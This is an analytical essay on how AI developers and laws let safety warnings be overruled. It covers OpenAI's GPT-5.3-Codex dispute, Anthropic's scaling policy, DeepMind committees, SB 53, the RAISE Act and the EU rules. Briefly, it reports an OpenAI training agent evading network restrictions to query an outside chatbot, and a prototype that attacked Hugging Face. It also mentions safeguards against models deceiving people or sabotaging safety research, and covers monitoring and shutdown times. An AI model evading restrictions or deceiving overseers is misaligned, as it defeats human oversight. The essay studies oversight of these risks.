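A company that interprets its own safety rules may not need to overrule anyone to release a model without required safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said that the High rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

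OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release.

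The framework's text gives some support to both sides. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the neighbouring description of the risk. Both points favour the Midas Project. But elsewhere the framework allows OpenAI to meet such a requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, which is close to what the company says its tests found. OpenAI might therefore have met the requirement by presenting that evidence in a safeguards report, but it argued instead that the rule did not apply.

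OpenAI's inconsistent handling of uncertainty is more worrying. In August 2026, it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. In February, it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, yet it concluded from substitute tests that the ability was absent. The company and its advisers agreed on that conclusion, so there was no recorded internal objection to override. Such agreement gives outsiders limited reassurance when the chief executive appoints the people who interpret the rule.

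### Stricter reviews from November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November after the company had begun rewriting its framework, describes stricter requirements. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model now goes through research, then use by OpenAI's staff, then release to outsiders. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, and may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient.

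The extra reviews give staff more chances to raise a warning before an approaching launch date makes it harder to do so. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further by requiring developers to document a frontier model's safety before continuing reinforcement learning on it. The company described a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as something to work towards.

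The new process leaves the balance of power much as it was. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, but 日本時事新聞's summary does not describe its involvement as compulsory. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, which makes incidents harder to hide. If people disagree about whether to publish, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive appoints.

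### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic's equivalent policy gives a named employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure the company follows it. Under the versions in force before February 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and this officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring two people to agree helps if the officer is willing to refuse. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is a co-founder, so he is less dependent on Amodei than an ordinary employee, though co-founders may share blind spots.

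The trust has more formal power because its purpose is to elect a majority of the board. But under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which gives them a regular chance to disagree in public. Anthropic says employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the scaling policy.

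In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause on its own, and separated Anthropic's commitments from its recommendations for the industry. It also introduced regular risk reports and rules for their outside review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, these reports cover the total risk, the risk that Anthropic adds, and the reasons for continuing. Anthropic can therefore state publicly that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still proceed.

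Leaders now find it harder to set a warning aside without giving reasons, but easier to set one aside overall, because they no longer have to argue that the model is safe. It may be enough to argue that stopping would achieve little because rivals would carry on.

If Anthropic's decision rests partly on that kind of argument, the board and the trust must approve it. The extra check is useful because the argument can lead each company to reject a delay that would be worthwhile if both accepted it. Suppose two companies have similar models with the same fault. Releasing either creates a 5% chance of a $2bn accident, and releasing both creates a 6% chance. Once one model is out, the other adds only one percentage point, or $20m in expected losses, so its developer won't accept a $50m delay to fix the fault. Both companies can reason this way, but if both waited, they would prevent $120m in expected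 losses at a cost of $100m.

OpenAI's rule allows it to relax its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions make the decision visible, but the chief executive can still take it without the board's approval.

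A board with a duty to approve releases can stop many more of them than a board with only a right to reverse decisions. Suppose a board would block 60% of the releases that its advisers warned against, but learns enough in time to consider only a quarter of them. It would stop 15% of those releases if it could only reverse decisions, but 60% if each release needed its approval.

Anthropic has also changed its limits often. It revised the February policy four more times by 8 July, about once every five weeks, according to the changelog in the latest version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may reflect better evidence, and Anthropic publishes marked-up versions for readers to compare. But a limit that the company can revise within weeks only weakly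 constrains the people who help revise it.

### Google DeepMind's committees

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives company committees the decision on whether to make a model generally available once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. Staff prepare a safety case, and what the framework calls the appropriate corporate governance function must judge it adequate before the release. An earlier version named several internal councils that could make this judgment.

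A committee should make it harder for one person to act alone, but much depends on who sits on it, whether a more senior executive can overrule it, and whether members can record a dissent. Google does not set out these details in its framework. METR counts internal and external oversight among the common elements of AI companies' policies, so the existence of a committee reveals little. A committee can also consider only the warning it receives, which was the problem with the edited assessment of Bard.

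### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on these procedures. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's compliance document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company promises to publish material changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage, so it would not cover a warning that a chatbot flatters its users.

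SB 53 also makes warnings harder to suppress. It bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must also share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A chief executive can therefore no longer count on keeping a warning from the board. But the board might not hear about it for up to three months, by which time the model could be in use.

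These protections do not cover everything that safety staff do. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect reports to officials and managers, but not conversations with independent researchers. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company fired them from its safety and alignment teams. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within their jobs. Two of them described extensive work with outside organisations. This is one side of an employment dispute, and none of them said that OpenAI had fired them for giving a warning.

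SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding, which gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law sets a low minimum standard, since a company can adopt whatever plan it chooses and change it as needed. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex.

The penalties are also small, at up to $1m per violation. In the earlier example, a company that would bear $1bn of the damage from an accident delays release only if the chance of an accident is above 5%. If the company were sure to be fined $1m for releasing the model, that threshold would fall only to 4.9%, so it would still release the model after the warning of a 3.9% chance.

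New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, so companies still decide whether to release their models.

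European law has stronger penalties. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply, while Meta declined. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing risks, send regulators a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and usually bring in independent evaluators. At OpenAI, the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary oversee compliance, and they probably could not resist the parent company's chief executive for long. But the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which is $600m for a company with revenue of $20bn. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that fine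 would cut the threshold in the example from 5% to 2%, and the company would delay.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

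None of the three would override stronger state laws. A weak federal law that did so could remove protections such as California's. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, partly because of how much state law it would have overridden.

| Safeguard | In force? | Could the chief executive set a warning aside alone? | Unseen? | Without giving reasons? |
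|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, if the group was consulted | Partly, since there is no duty to answer the group |
| OpenAI's board committee | Yes | Yes, unless the board steps in | Not if the committee is informed | Not if the committee asks |
| Anthropic's board and trust, when rivals' risks are part of the argument | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Google DeepMind's committees | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
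| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Harder, because directors receive staff reports | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Harder after an incident | Partly |
| EU law and code of practice | Yes | Yes, but regulators can intervene | Harder | No |
| MONITOR Act | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No | Yes, unless the government blocks the model | Harder | Unclear |

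### Speed

Companies object that outside approval would delay safe releases, and this is a reasonable objection for ordinary models. In the earlier example, acting on the test team's warnings prevents an average of $16m in accident damage per release and causes $10.3m in delays, a net gain of $5.7m. If every release also had to wait a week for a regulator to confirm the team's verdict, at a cost of $8m, the process would cost more than it saved. But if the accident would cost $200bn, the same warnings would prevent an average of $1.6bn in damage per release, and the extra week would hardly matter. Outside approval therefore makes most sense for the few models that could cause harm on that scale.

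A company does not have to wait for a committee to stop a dangerous system. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got around the company's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI's control system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore comes from deciding to give the order, and giving on-call staff clear authority to do so would make the company faster and safer.

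### Secrecy

Companies can't publish every test result, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would be dangerous. They also have trade secrets to protect. SB 53 lets companies redact text for these reasons, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Directors, regulators and outside reviewers can read material that the public can't, so the need for secrecy justifies choosing readers carefully but not withholding the material from everyone.

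Secrecy creates a larger problem before a model is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that pre-release tests do not catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff use it. The research prototype that attacked Hugging Face later confirmed this. OpenAI's new reviews before internal use partly address the problem, but outsiders still depend on the company to tell them that an unreleased model exists.

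### Captured reviewers

Reviewers may become too dependent on the company they review. Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism that the assessors' access was far narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

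That last rule undermines one of the main benefits of an outside reviewer. An employee who is afraid to tell a manager about a problem is unlikely to tell an assessor who must first notify the company. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, publication and resolving disputes.

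Reviewers with limited access can still be useful. NPR noted that a recent METR report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research had alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new rules. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four organisations it chose. OpenAI still decides whom to invite and what they may see. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would not need a company's invitation, but they would answer to officials with their own political incentives.
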